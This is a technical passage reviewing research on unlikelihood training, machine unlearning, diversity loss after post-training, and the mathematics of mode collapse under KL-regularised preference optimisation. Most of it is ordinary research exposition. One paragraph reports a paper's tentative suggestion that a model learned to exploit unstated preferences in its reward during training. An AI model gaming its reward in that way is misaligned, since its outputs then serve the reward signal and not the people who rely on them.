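In *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) applied the loss to four chatbot faults: copying from the conversation, repetition within a reply, overuse of common words and self-contradiction. Repetition was worst in long answers to questions, where penalising repeated sequences of words cut the repetition score from 0.617 to 0.055. Perplexity rose only from 21.0 to 21.4, and the answers overlapped more with human ones.

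Penalising one fault could worsen another. In conversations based on Wikipedia passages, a penalty on copying reduced the copied share from 0.441 to 0.229, but repetition within replies rose from 0.014 to 0.037. Penalising both reduced both below their original levels.

To correct the overuse of common words, Li and colleagues penalised each word according to how much more often the model used it than people did. They divided the vocabulary by frequency into four groups, which make up 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of human usage. With the strongest penalty, the most common group fell from 49.1 to 39.9 per cent of the model's usage, almost exactly the human level. Most of that share moved to the next group, which rose from 28.2 to 33.9 per cent, while the rarest words gained only half a percentage point and stayed below their human share. A penalty would be expected to have this effect, since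 tokens that are already fairly likely gain the most. Perplexity rose from 11.4 to 14.4.

Sampling from the model's full distribution matched human word frequencies more closely, with 10.1 per cent of words in the rarest group, but the replies overlapped less with the human ones. The penalty's advantage was that it reduced the overuse of common words while letting the model pick its most likely reply.

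For contradictions, the penalty applied to whole sentences, such as "I love running" from a speaker who has said they dislike it. Ordinary training had made contradictions more likely than many sensible replies, perhaps because they share many words with the earlier statement. The penalty made contradictions much less likely, raising their average perplexity from 12.5 to 249. It also raised the perplexity of one group of consistent replies from 17.5 to 26.6, even though training rewarded such replies. In a second test with full conversations, consistent replies became slightly more likely. Penalising whole sentences can therefore work when training also includes good alternatives, but it may also make similar, acceptable sentences less likely.

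### Later methods for reducing repetition

The main criticism of unlikelihood training is that it reduces predictive accuracy too much for the amount of repetition it removes. *Straight to the Gradient* (Lin, Han and Joty, 2021) proposed an alternative called ScaleGrad. During training, ScaleGrad multiplies the probability of every word not yet used in the text by a number below one, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. The model must raise its scores for new words further to compensate, and training pushes it more strongly away from words already used. The scaling is not applied when the model generates text, but the higher scores remain.

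On GPT-2 with greedy decoding, ScaleGrad reduced the proportion of repeated three-word runs from 0.424 to 0.143, while the token-level unlikelihood loss reduced it to 0.291. Perplexity rose from 13.2 to 14.2 with ScaleGrad and to 16.1 with unlikelihood. Human judges preferred ScaleGrad's continuations in 70.5 per cent of comparisons. However, the experiment left out the sequence-level loss, which had produced most of the improvement in Welleck and colleagues' greedy results.

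The formula doesn't support Lin and colleagues' further argument that unlikelihood training can lower the probability of the correct word when an unwanted word is very likely. They assume that training reduces the gradient, but it reduces the loss. Under the combined loss, the correct word's logit always rises, and it rises more when the unwanted word is more likely. Their measurements are therefore better evidence against the method than their explanation is.

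Another approach rewards the model directly for avoiding repetition. In *Implicit Unlikelihood Training*, Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin (2021) alternated ordinary training, the sequence-level penalty and reinforcement learning whose reward was one minus the repetition score. For a small GPT-2 under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, the best setting reduced repetition to 0.005, compared with 0.056 for the penalty alone, at almost the same perplexity. Under nucleus sampling at 0.9, both methods had a repetition score of 0.006, so the extra reward mattered mainly under greedy decoding.

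### Penalising whole texts to make a model forget

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular training examples, such as private details or copyrighted books, without training a new model from scratch. Developers specify a forget set of texts to remove and a retain set of texts whose content the model should keep. Ideally, the resulting model behaves as if it had never been trained on the forget set.

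A common test, TOFU, uses 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers train a model on all of them and then try to make it forget some, usually 1, 5 or 10 per cent. Because the authors don't exist, the model can't have learned about them elsewhere.

The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by lowering the log probability of each text in the forget set. This log p penalty has no natural stopping point. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that gradient ascent quickly reduced a model's general performance on TOFU to zero. Forgetting improved briefly and then got worse, because a model producing gibberish doesn't resemble one that never saw the texts.

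In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a model trained by gradient ascent was asked about the jobs of an invented author's parents. It answered by repeating the word "always" until the end of the response. The squeezing effect is a plausible explanation.

The damage also affects answers to questions unrelated to the forgotten texts. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that correctly placed the Eiffel Tower in Paris and then wrote "work" over and over, even though its training had included examples to retain. This answer got full marks on a standard measure of overlap with the correct answer, so Yuan and colleagues added a measure of the entropy of the words within each answer.

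### How negative preference optimisation limits the push

Zhang and colleagues' alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), is DPO without the chosen answer. It minimises

(2/β) log( 1 + r^β ), where r = π(answer)/π_ref(answer).

As the answer becomes less likely, r approaches zero and so does the loss, which gives it the floor that gradient ascent lacks. The update is the gradient-ascent update multiplied by

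2r^β / (1 + r^β).

This weight is 1 at the start, when r = 1, and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. With β = 0.1, an answer that has become a thousand times less likely still gets 67 per cent of the original push. If each token in a 100-token answer becomes half as likely, the whole answer becomes 2^100 times less likely and gets only 0.2 per cent of the original push.

NPO slows the collapse but doesn't rule it out. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified classifier, the distance from the starting model grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO. NPO also applies a single weight to the whole answer, so until that weight fades, the loss still pushes down the least likely tokens hardest.

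On TOFU, when the task was to forget 10 per cent of the authors, only NPO combined with training on the retain set produced a model that passed a statistical test of similarity to a retrained model and kept most of its general ability. With adjusted weights, the combination could forget 90 per cent. Zhang and colleagues also report more diverse and readable output, but their evidence is sample answers, and they describe the answers to forgotten questions as false statements built on similar templates. The model improved by producing sentences instead of gibberish, which is a low standard for diversity.

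### What unlearning does to fluency and variety

Later tests show that NPO can still damage a model's writing. *ReLearn* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on questions about private information, using GPT-4o to rate fluency from 1 to 5. The paper's own method, also called ReLearn, uses no explicit penalty. It trains the model on new, deliberately vague answers, which replace the old answers and so lower their probability.

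| Method | Facts forgotten | Other facts kept | Fluency on forgotten questions | Fluency on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.02 | 0.98 | 4.90 | 4.99 |
| Gradient ascent plus retain-set training | 1.00 | 0.06 | 1.01 | 1.39 |
| NPO plus retain-set training | 0.99 | 0.45 | 1.12 | 3.76 |
| NPO plus a KL penalty on the retain set | 0.82 | 0.35 | 4.65 | 4.75 |
| ReLearn | 0.88 | 0.74 | 4.94 | 4.99 |

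NPO with retain-set training preserved answers to other questions much better than gradient ascent did, but its answers to forgotten questions were almost as broken. With a KL penalty instead of retain-set training, the model stayed fluent but forgot less. ReLearn also forgot less than the harshest methods, but it kept far more of the other facts.

Perplexity was misleading here because a word that repeats endlessly is easy to predict. Answers from the gradient-ascent model had a perplexity of 1.33, far better than the original model's 8.60. *Erasing Without Remembering* (2025) measures fluency by the entropy of two- and three-word runs, which catches repetition but would also give a high score to a random jumble of words.

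Unlearning can make a model's text repetitive or incoherent. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), gradient ascent led to repeated words, NPO to repeated sentences, and a third method, SCRUB, to fragments. In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026), a mild setting of an added unlearning term made answers more coherent than the base method did, while stronger settings made them less coherent. The most coherent model did not get the best forgetting score, because gibberish also doesn't reveal the forgotten answer.

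After unlearning, a model can still give fluent answers that paraphrase the text it was trained to forget. NPO reduced the probability of one TOFU answer from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model's output still indicated, in different words, that the author wrote in English. Li and colleagues tracked groups of alternative answers during training and found that probability moved to answers that were already likely, which tended to be paraphrases. Gradient ascent had the same effect at first, before the model broke down. Extending the penalty to answers the model itself generated with high confidence raised a combined score for forgetting and usefulness from 0.58 to 0.61 on a small model, compared with 0.64 for retraining. On a larger model, the gain was only 0.01.

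*Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) similarly argues that suppressing a single token may just promote its closest synonym, which leaves the distribution as narrow as before. Its method instead directly raises the entropy among the most likely candidates. Yuan and colleagues likewise train for maximum entropy on material the model is meant to forget, so that it has no most likely answer to reveal.

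Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, take the opposite approach and lower entropy on questions about the material to be forgotten. They found that models which seemed to have forgotten a fact under greedy decoding often revealed it when sampled repeatedly. Concentrating probability on a safe answer makes such leaks less likely. Because this could also narrow the model's other answers, their loss includes a small term that raises entropy on the retain set, the data the model should still remember.

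## How much diversity do models lose after pretraining, and at which stage?

Developers turn a base model into an assistant mainly through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, together called post-training. Penalties on particular words or texts are a small part of this process. Post-training often makes a model's answers far less varied. In one family of open models, Karouzos and colleagues found that the finished versions kept only about a third of the base model's variety in meaning. The largest loss came from supervised fine-tuning, which uses no rejected answers or negative rewards.

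### RLHF and summaries

Janus had blamed RLHF for mode collapse in a model that turned out not to have been trained with it. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues ran a controlled comparison in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). They fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, then trained a copy of the fine-tuned model further with RLHF, using a reward model built from about 64,000 human comparisons. Each model wrote 16 summaries for each of 500 posts.

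The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much less varied in wording and meaning. Its summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike, which suggests it had drifted towards one style whatever the input. A third measure, based on whether summaries contradict each other, showed no meaningful difference between the models.

Kirk and colleagues also used the reward model to select the best of 16 summaries from the fine-tuned model, without further training. Across different posts, the selected summaries were at least as varied in wording and meaning as ordinary samples. Selecting for high reward therefore doesn't by itself explain the drift towards one style.

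Kirk and colleagues tried four KL penalty strengths, from 0.01 to 1, and found that stronger penalties reduced diversity further and generally made the summaries worse. They don't explain why, although one might expect a stronger penalty to preserve diversity, since it holds the policy closer to the more varied fine-tuned model.

Their result may not extend to longer answers. In initial tests on general instructions, they saw no meaningful difference in diversity between RLHF and fine-tuning. They suspect this was because of the diversity measures, which suit short texts and can be affected by the greater length of RLHF answers.

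### Three routes from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity at more stages and on a wider range of tasks. They compared 13 versions of Olmo 3, each with 7 billion parameters and trained from the same base model. The 15 tasks include summarising, coding, mathematics, story writing and questions on contested topics. Each model gave 16 answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.6, and the comparison covers only the final answers, excluding any reasoning before them.

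The models were trained in three ways. The Think models, which reason at length before answering, went through fine-tuning, DPO and RLVR. Their fine-tuning data came from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct models, which answer directly, went through the same three stages with different data. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The table shows how much each stage changed the average embedding distance between answers to the same prompt, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

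| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

Sampling settings explain little of this. The base model's diversity was only modestly higher at its recommended settings than at those used for the comparison.

In the Instruct row, fine-tuning began from the fine-tuned Think model rather than the base model. The Think model had 38 per cent of the base model's diversity, and Instruct fine-tuning raised that to 62 per cent. Diversity rose on 13 of the 15 tasks. The same training method therefore cut diversity sharply with one dataset and restored part of it with another.

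Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of sources. They argue that two related teacher models write similar solutions, so a student that imitates them produces less varied outputs, while the Instruct data drew on several models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. This is plausible, but the Instruct data also left out the reasoning and added examples of calling software functions, and its training had a different starting point. Testing the explanation would require training the same model on otherwise similar data from two teachers and from many.

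DPO's effect is also hard to judge from the averages. DPO removed much more diversity from Instruct than from Think, perhaps because Think had little diversity left, but the two models were also trained on different preference pairs. Results varied widely by task. When Instruct predicted the output of a program, DPO removed 63 per cent of the base model's diversity. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DPO added 21 per cent, and reinforcement learning then removed 37 per cent.

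The final stage had no KL penalty, and Karouzos and colleagues suggest that this let the Think model again produce kinds of answers that earlier training had suppressed. The Instruct model went through the same kind of reinforcement learning, but its answers became slightly less diverse, so the missing penalty can't be the whole explanation.

### Why reinforcement learning alone kept so much

RL-Zero models kept between 71 and 105 per cent of the base model's diversity, depending on the task, partly because the training often changed little. On GSM8K, they got 50 to 61 per cent of answers right, compared with 56 per cent for the base model, 80 per cent for Instruct and 93 per cent for Think. An AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's about half the time.

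One longer run, which rewarded working code, is an exception. On the 164 programming problems that OpenAI had used to test Codex, it raised the success rate for a single attempt from 1.6 to 66.5 per cent. The average distance between the trained model's answers was 0.44, slightly above the base model's 0.41, but its correct programs were more alike, at 0.07 compared with 0.12.

Karouzos and colleagues also argue that the type of reward matters. The model rewarded for following instructions kept 99 per cent of the base model's diversity on average, while a shorter coding run kept 88 per cent. They suggest that pass-or-fail tests of code leave less room for variety. But much of the gap between the two models comes from one task, predicting program outputs, where the instruction-following model's diversity doubled. The longer coding run also kept more diversity than the shorter one on all eight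 summarising, instruction, story-writing and open-discussion tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that coding rewards steadily narrow a model.

### Does reasoning before the answer cause the narrowing?

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether the Think models give similar answers because they reason their way to the same conclusion each time. When the models had to answer without reasoning, accuracy fell sharply on hard tasks (by 32 percentage points on geometry problems, for example), but diversity stayed low on most tasks. They conclude that training built the low diversity into the model and that changing the answer format can't undo it.

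Their scores for summarising don't fit that conclusion. Without reasoning, the average distance between summaries of the same Reddit post rose from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. It also roughly doubled for two collections of news articles. The summaries also became much worse, so some of the added variety may have been error.

### Fine-tuning can correct diversity in both directions

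If fine-tuning makes a model copy the spread of its data, good data should widen a narrow model and narrow one that is too varied. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested this by comparing models with people. Their measure is the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match:

C(p) = Σ p_i².

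If people answer the sea-mammal question with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, two people picked at random give the same answer 54 per cent of the time. This is their collision probability. Dividing the model's collision probability by the human one gives a ratio R, which is above 1 if the model is too narrow and below 1 if it is too varied. A model that gives each of the three answers a probability of one third has an R of 0.62.

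When developers train on a limited sample, the result varies from run to run. For a single token, the average ratio over many runs is

E[R] = 1 + [ variance + Σ b_i² + 2 Σ p_i b_i ] / C(p),

where p is the human distribution, b_i is the average error in the model's probability for answer i, and the variance measures how much the probabilities differ between runs. The variance and the squared errors can only raise R. The last term is negative if the model tends to give common human answers too little probability, and it can outweigh the other two. In the example with equal thirds, and no variation between runs, the squared errors contribute +0.21 and the last term −0.41, so the model is too varied overall. Fine-tuning on a small sample can therefore leave a model with either problem.

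More data helps because the gap between the two collision probabilities can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. If that divergence is 0.01, the gap is at most 0.1. This bound is weak for long texts because divergence adds up over tokens, and once the total reaches 1, the bound no longer limits the gap.

Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small instruction-following models on answers to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked for one of the listed answers. Before fine-tuning, three of the models gave answers that were too narrow on every survey, with median ratios from 1.6 to 2.9. After about 3,000 examples, all four had median ratios within 10 per cent of 1 on every survey. Training on fewer examples could make the answers narrower. The model that began closest to human diversity rose to a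 ratio of 2.22 on one survey before it recovered.

They repeated the experiment with human-written solutions to coding problems, this time comparing the structure of the code. Before fine-tuning, two models were too varied and two were too narrow, with ratios from 0.74 to 1.64. Fine-tuning on the full dataset moved all four ratios closer to 1.

A ratio of 1 doesn't show that a model gives the right answers in the right proportions, because a model that output "shark" 70 per cent of the time could match the human collision probability exactly. The results do show that fine-tuning has no built-in tendency to narrow the range of answers, which supports the view that the Think models' large loss of diversity came from their data and not from the method. Preference training is different, because its objective can favour a few answers even with unlimited data.

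### Fewer mistakes or fewer good answers?

Karouzos and colleagues compared the diversity of all answers with the diversity of the correct ones on tasks that software can check. These tasks included IFEval, which tests whether answers follow instructions such as length limits, and MBPP, a set of short programming problems.

| Task | Model | Answers correct (%) | Distance, all answers | Distance, correct answers |
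|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Base | 45 | 0.349 | 0.333 |
| IFEval | Think | 79 | 0.196 | 0.187 |
| MBPP | Base | 19 | 0.291 | 0.196 |
| MBPP | Think | 44 | 0.089 | 0.064 |
| GSM8K | Base | 52 | 0.172 | 0.135 |
| GSM8K | Think | 93 | 0.051 | 0.050 |

On IFEval, the base model's correct answers were almost as varied as its full set of answers, so removing mistakes can't explain much of the drop in diversity. Karouzos and colleagues report that 83 per cent of the drop persisted among correct answers on IFEval, compared with 57 to 64 per cent on mathematics, 38 per cent on MBPP and less than 10 per cent on the Codex problems.

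The exact share of the loss due to real narrowing is uncertain. Dividing the fall in the last column by the fall in the column before it gives about 95 per cent for IFEval and 65 per cent for MBPP, well above the reported figures. The correct-only scores also require at least two correct answers per prompt, so the base model's scores come from problems it could already solve. By either calculation, real narrowing accounts for more of the loss on IFEval than on MBPP.

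The loss of variety among correct answers limits how much repeated sampling can improve accuracy. A common technique, majority voting, samples several answers and keeps the most frequent one. With 16 samples, it raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 56 to 80 per cent but the Think model's by only 0.4 percentage points. The Think model had less room to improve, so it is fairer to compare models of equal accuracy. On a set of algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and the Think model without reasoning each got about 49 per cent right. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model without reasoning.

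Voting can't help when the most common answer is wrong. On TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions, voting lowered accuracy for both the base model and the narrower models derived from it.

### When the measures disagree

Whether diversity appears to rise or fall after pretraining can depend on the measure. On story writing, the finished models scored much higher than the base model for variety of wording but much lower for variety of meaning.

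| Measure | Base | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied wording (EAD) | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Vendi score | 6.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Contradiction score | 1.16 | 1.12 | 1.02 |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the trained models use many different words to express similar content. The base model's low wording score could also come from repetition within individual stories, because EAD pools the text of all 16 samples. The Vendi score shows the same pattern as the embedding distance, but it isn't independent confirmation because both are computed from the same embeddings.

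The contradiction score hardly moved for Think, but that doesn't necessarily mean its stories still differed in substance. The software compares sentences by position, matching the third sentence of one story with the third of another, so two stories with the same plot can contradict each other because their characters have different names. Karouzos and colleagues say they can't tell whether such contradictions on contested topics reflect a range of opinions or just incoherence.

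Measures of diversity in meaning can also miss similarities between outputs. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper, classifies stories by how they open and by their emotional arc (how feeling rises and falls over the plot). Both became less varied even when training used techniques designed to preserve diversity. The paper tentatively suggests that the model learned to exploit unstated preferences in the reward, which training then amplified. A technique may therefore raise the usual diversity scores without making plots more varied.

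*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measures the diversity of both token probabilities and finished answers at each stage of training. It reports that fine-tuning and reward-based training affect these two kinds of diversity differently.

Image generators provide an extreme case. A flow-based model starts from random noise and turns it into a picture over many small steps. During reinforcement learning, each step moves the picture towards a point the model predicts and then adds a fixed amount of random noise. If the picture consists of d numbers and the noise has variance s², the entropy of a step is

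H = (d/2) [ 1 + log(2πs²) ].

The model's prediction doesn't appear in this formula, so training can't change the entropy. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the pictures can still converge, because training can steer different starting noise towards similar portraits or living rooms. In the paper's experiments, entropy stayed almost constant while the variety of the images fell. Rewarding this kind of entropy wouldn't prevent the collapse, so the paper measures spread with a separate model that recognises what the images show. Token entropy in a language model does change during training, but it can also fail to reflect convergence, as with the wedding stories.

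Li, Agrawal and colleagues measured diversity inside language models in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025). They fed passages of web text to a model and recorded the list of numbers it computed internally for each passage. They then calculated the effective number of independent directions in which these lists vary, using the same entropy formula as the Vendi score. For Tülu 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, this number rose during fine-tuning and DPO and fell during RLVR. Diversity in the Think models' answers moved in the opposite direction at all three stages.

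The two findings can both be right. The internal measure depends on how differently a model represents different texts, while the answer-based measure depends on how much its replies to one prompt vary. A model could learn finer distinctions between questions and still answer each one the same way every time. The findings also come from different models and training data.

The internal narrowing coincided with a change in problem solving. After 2,400 steps of RLVR, Tülu solved more competition mathematics problems than before when allowed 16 attempts at each, but fewer when allowed 256. Li and colleagues describe their evidence as mainly correlational, so it doesn't establish that the narrowing caused the drop at 256 attempts.

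## Why does optimising for preferences favour a few answers?

Fine-tuning on enough human examples can reproduce the spread of human answers, but preference training optimises the balance between high reward and closeness to the reference model. A short calculation gives the optimal policy exactly. At settings developers commonly use, this policy puts nearly all its probability on a few answers, even with unlimited data and perfect training.

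### The policy that training aims for

RLHF maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model:

J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ),

where the sums run over all possible responses y to a prompt and R is the reward. Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / [ π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) ] ).

The terms in square brackets don't sum to one. Dividing them by their total, Z, produces a probability distribution:

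π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z.

The objective then equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. Z doesn't depend on the policy, so the objective is highest when that divergence is zero, which means π* is the best policy.

DPO has the same target. Rearranging the formula gives R(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Subtracting the rejected answer's reward from the chosen answer's cancels the β log Z term and leaves the expression inside the DPO loss. This derivation doesn't show how DPO's updates move probability during training.

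### Four opinions

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that people prefer answer a to answer b is exp(R_a) / (exp(R_a) + exp(R_b)), where R is an answer's reward. With more than two answers, the chance that people prefer a given answer to all the others is its exp(R) divided by the sum of exp(R) over all the answers.

Suppose 55, 20, 15 and 10 per cent of people hold four different opinions. Rewards equal to the logarithms of these shares fit the preference data, and in a direct comparison the first opinion beats the second 73 per cent of the time. If the reference model gives each opinion a probability of one quarter, each opinion's target probability is proportional to its share raised to the power 1/β.

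| β | First opinion (%) | Second (%) | Third (%) | Fourth (%) | Effective number of opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 | 24 | 20 | 17 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 55 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 81 | 11 | 6 | 3 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | more than 99.9 | 0.004 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 1.0 |

At β = 1 the model reproduces the population, and at 0.1 it almost always gives the majority opinion. The reward model is accurate in every row and the reference model is neutral, so neither causes this concentration. Assuming a neutral reference also understates the concentration that would occur if the reference model already matched the population. The first opinion would then get 81 per cent even at β = 1, because the reference and the reward would both favour it.

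*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to show that the policy can't collapse completely, because any answer the reference model can produce keeps a probability above zero. But at β = 0.1, the second opinion would appear only about once in 25,000 answers.

### Rare good answers stay rare

Dividing one target probability by another removes Z:

π*(a) / π*(b) = [ π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) ] × exp( (R_a − R_b) / β ).

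GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, identify two problems in this ratio. The first is that small differences in reward become enormous differences in probability. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, an answer with a reward advantage of 0.1 becomes more than 10^43 times as likely as an equally typical alternative.

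The other problem arises when rewards are equal, as in RLVR, where every right answer usually earns 1. The exponential is then 1, so the two answers keep the odds they had in the reference model. Suppose the reference model answers the sea-mammal question with "dolphin" 70 per cent of the time, "whale" 20 per cent and "shark" 10 per cent. With a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and β = 0.1, the target is 78 per cent "dolphin", 22 per cent "whale" and almost no "shark". "Dolphin" is still 3.5 times as likely as "whale", as it would be for any value of β.

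The probability of "whale" rises slightly in this target, but one log p step against "shark" cut it from 20 to 14 per cent. The squeezing effect therefore comes from the training steps, not the target.

To counter this, GX-Chen and colleagues propose MARA, a method that gives rare good answers a bonus. Among the answers above a quality threshold, MARA picks the one most likely under the reference model as an anchor. Every other answer above the threshold gets the anchor's reward plus β log(π_ref(anchor)/π_ref(answer)). In the example, the reward for "whale" becomes 1.125, and the target distribution gives "dolphin" and "whale" equal probability.

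To test this, researchers trained a small model to produce a random integer, either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the original model favoured. Many MARA runs stayed close to an even split. The result supports the remedy better than the explanation, because when rewards are equal, the training target preserves the original model's odds, so it doesn't eliminate the less likely number. Something in the training process must have added to the narrowing, perhaps chance imbalances between the two numbers that a weak KL penalty didn't correct.

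The benefit was less clear for open-ended questions. The estimated number of distinct ideas in ten answers was 4.0 before training, 3.9 to 4.0 after two standard reinforcement learning methods, and 4.1 or 4.6 with MARA, depending on the KL penalty. Each average has a standard error of about 0.25. The mean embedding distance fell from 0.22 to about 0.19 with or without MARA.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the collapse to the objective, specifically to maximising average reward. The KL penalty only opposes this pressure, so developers must tune the penalty carefully. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the outcome's current probability, to make each outcome's probability proportional to its reward. This would also make "dolphin" and "whale" equally likely.

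### Would a different divergence help?

A common explanation for lost diversity is that RLHF uses the wrong version of the KL divergence. The usual version, reverse KL, averages over the policy's answers, while forward KL averages over the reference model's answers. The textbook example fits a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks. Minimising reverse KL places the curve on one peak, while minimising forward KL stretches it across both, which is why reverse KL has a reputation for "mode seeking" and forward KL for "mass covering".

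GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this contrast doesn't carry over. A single bell curve is too simple to match two peaks, but a language model can represent both, and a model that matches its target exactly minimises either divergence. The penalty also measures distance from the reference model, not from the target, so changing the penalty changes the target itself. With a forward KL penalty, the target becomes

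π*(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y)),

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Equally good answers again keep their reference odds, and a small β again concentrates probability on the highest reward.

The type of penalty still matters at moderate strengths. For the four opinions at β = 0.1, forward KL gives the majority opinion 94 per cent and each of the others between 1 and 3 per cent, whereas reverse KL leaves the others almost nothing. At β = 0.001, both give the majority opinion more than 99.9 per cent.

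Experiments with DPO also show that the choice of divergence affects diversity. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) introduced f-DPO, which lets developers choose among several divergences. Reverse KL usually gave the best alignment but reduced diversity, and other divergences allowed a compromise between them. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists forward KL, the Jensen–Shannon divergence and α-divergences among the options. It also describes the χ² divergence as a stronger restraint, which researchers use to stop a model from over-optimising its reward.

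### Preference collapse

If 51 per cent of people prefer one answer and 49 per cent another, a model that maximises reward alone always gives the first. The KL penalty prevents this, but *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that it also passes on the reference model's biases. With two possible answers and a penalty weight of β = 1, each answer's final share is proportional to its share under the reference model multiplied by the share of people the reward model predicts will prefer it. If 60 per cent of people prefer an answer that the reference model gives only 1 per cent of the time, the model will give it 1.5 per cent of the time after ideal training.

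Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which a model virtually ignores minority preferences. To see how often it might occur, they sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B. The reference model usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even.

They suspect that differences in length are partly responsible, since a response's probability shrinks with every added token. This makes the result less alarming, because two responses can have very unequal probabilities even if the model expresses the two opinions equally often. A long defence of an opinion is less likely than a short one, but the opinion's total probability is the sum over every way of expressing it.

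Their remedy is a different regulariser, the term that training adds to the reward to keep the policy in check. They look for a function S such that maximising Σ π_i (R_i + S(π_i)) reproduces the population's shares. At the maximum, R_i + S(π_i) + π_i S′(π_i) must be the same for every answer. Matching the population requires R_i to equal log π_i plus a constant, so

S(π) + π S′(π) = −log π + constant.

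The solution is S(π) = −log π, apart from terms that don't affect the best policy. The average of −log π under the policy is its entropy, so the preference-matching objective is reward plus entropy with a weight of one. This is the β = 1 row of the table, with a uniform reference model.

A uniform reference gives gibberish and sensible text the same probability, so the method failed on OPT-1.3B, a small model. The model's perplexity reached 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the entropy term only to responses that are reasonably likely under the reference model, and keep the KL penalty for the rest.

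This conditional version brought Llama-2-7B closer to the reward model's preferences but didn't make its text more varied. The KL divergence between the two, measured on pairs of responses, fell from 2.23 to 1.57. The entropy of the model's output also fell, from 1.05 to 0.79, while average length rose from 108 to 254 tokens. Entropy was lower than under standard RLHF at every setting reported for this model.

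### Annotators' liking for familiar text

So far the rewards have reflected what people think of the answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that preference data also contains typicality bias, a tendency to favour familiar text regardless of its quality. They cite psychological findings that people like what they have seen before and trust what is easy to read. Their model of the reward is

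R(y) = R_true(y) + α log π_ref(y),

where α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the formula for the target gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) exp( R_true(y)/β ).

Among equally good answers, the bias works like a lower temperature, so ideal training no longer preserves the reference model's odds but sharpens them.

To measure α, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses with matching correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and helpfulness. The response to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model. A response one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair had 42 to 47 per cent higher odds of being rated more helpful.

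They also checked four other preference datasets with five base models. The preferred response was the more typical one in 54 to 62 per cent of pairs. This evidence is weaker than the HelpSteer result because GPT-4, not people, labelled one of the datasets, and the test didn't control for correctness. Even in HelpSteer, equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, so part of α may reflect real differences in quality.

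The size of the effect depends heavily on the length of the answers. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log probability per token, but their formula uses the log probability of the whole response, so α has to be divided by the number of tokens. For the one-word answers "dolphin" and "whale", an α of 0.57 at β = 0.1 would raise the odds from 3.5 to 1 to about 4,400 to 1. For two 100-token answers, α falls to 0.0057, and odds of 3.5 to 1 would rise only to 3.8 to 1. The sharpening would be strong again for these longer answers at β = 0.001.

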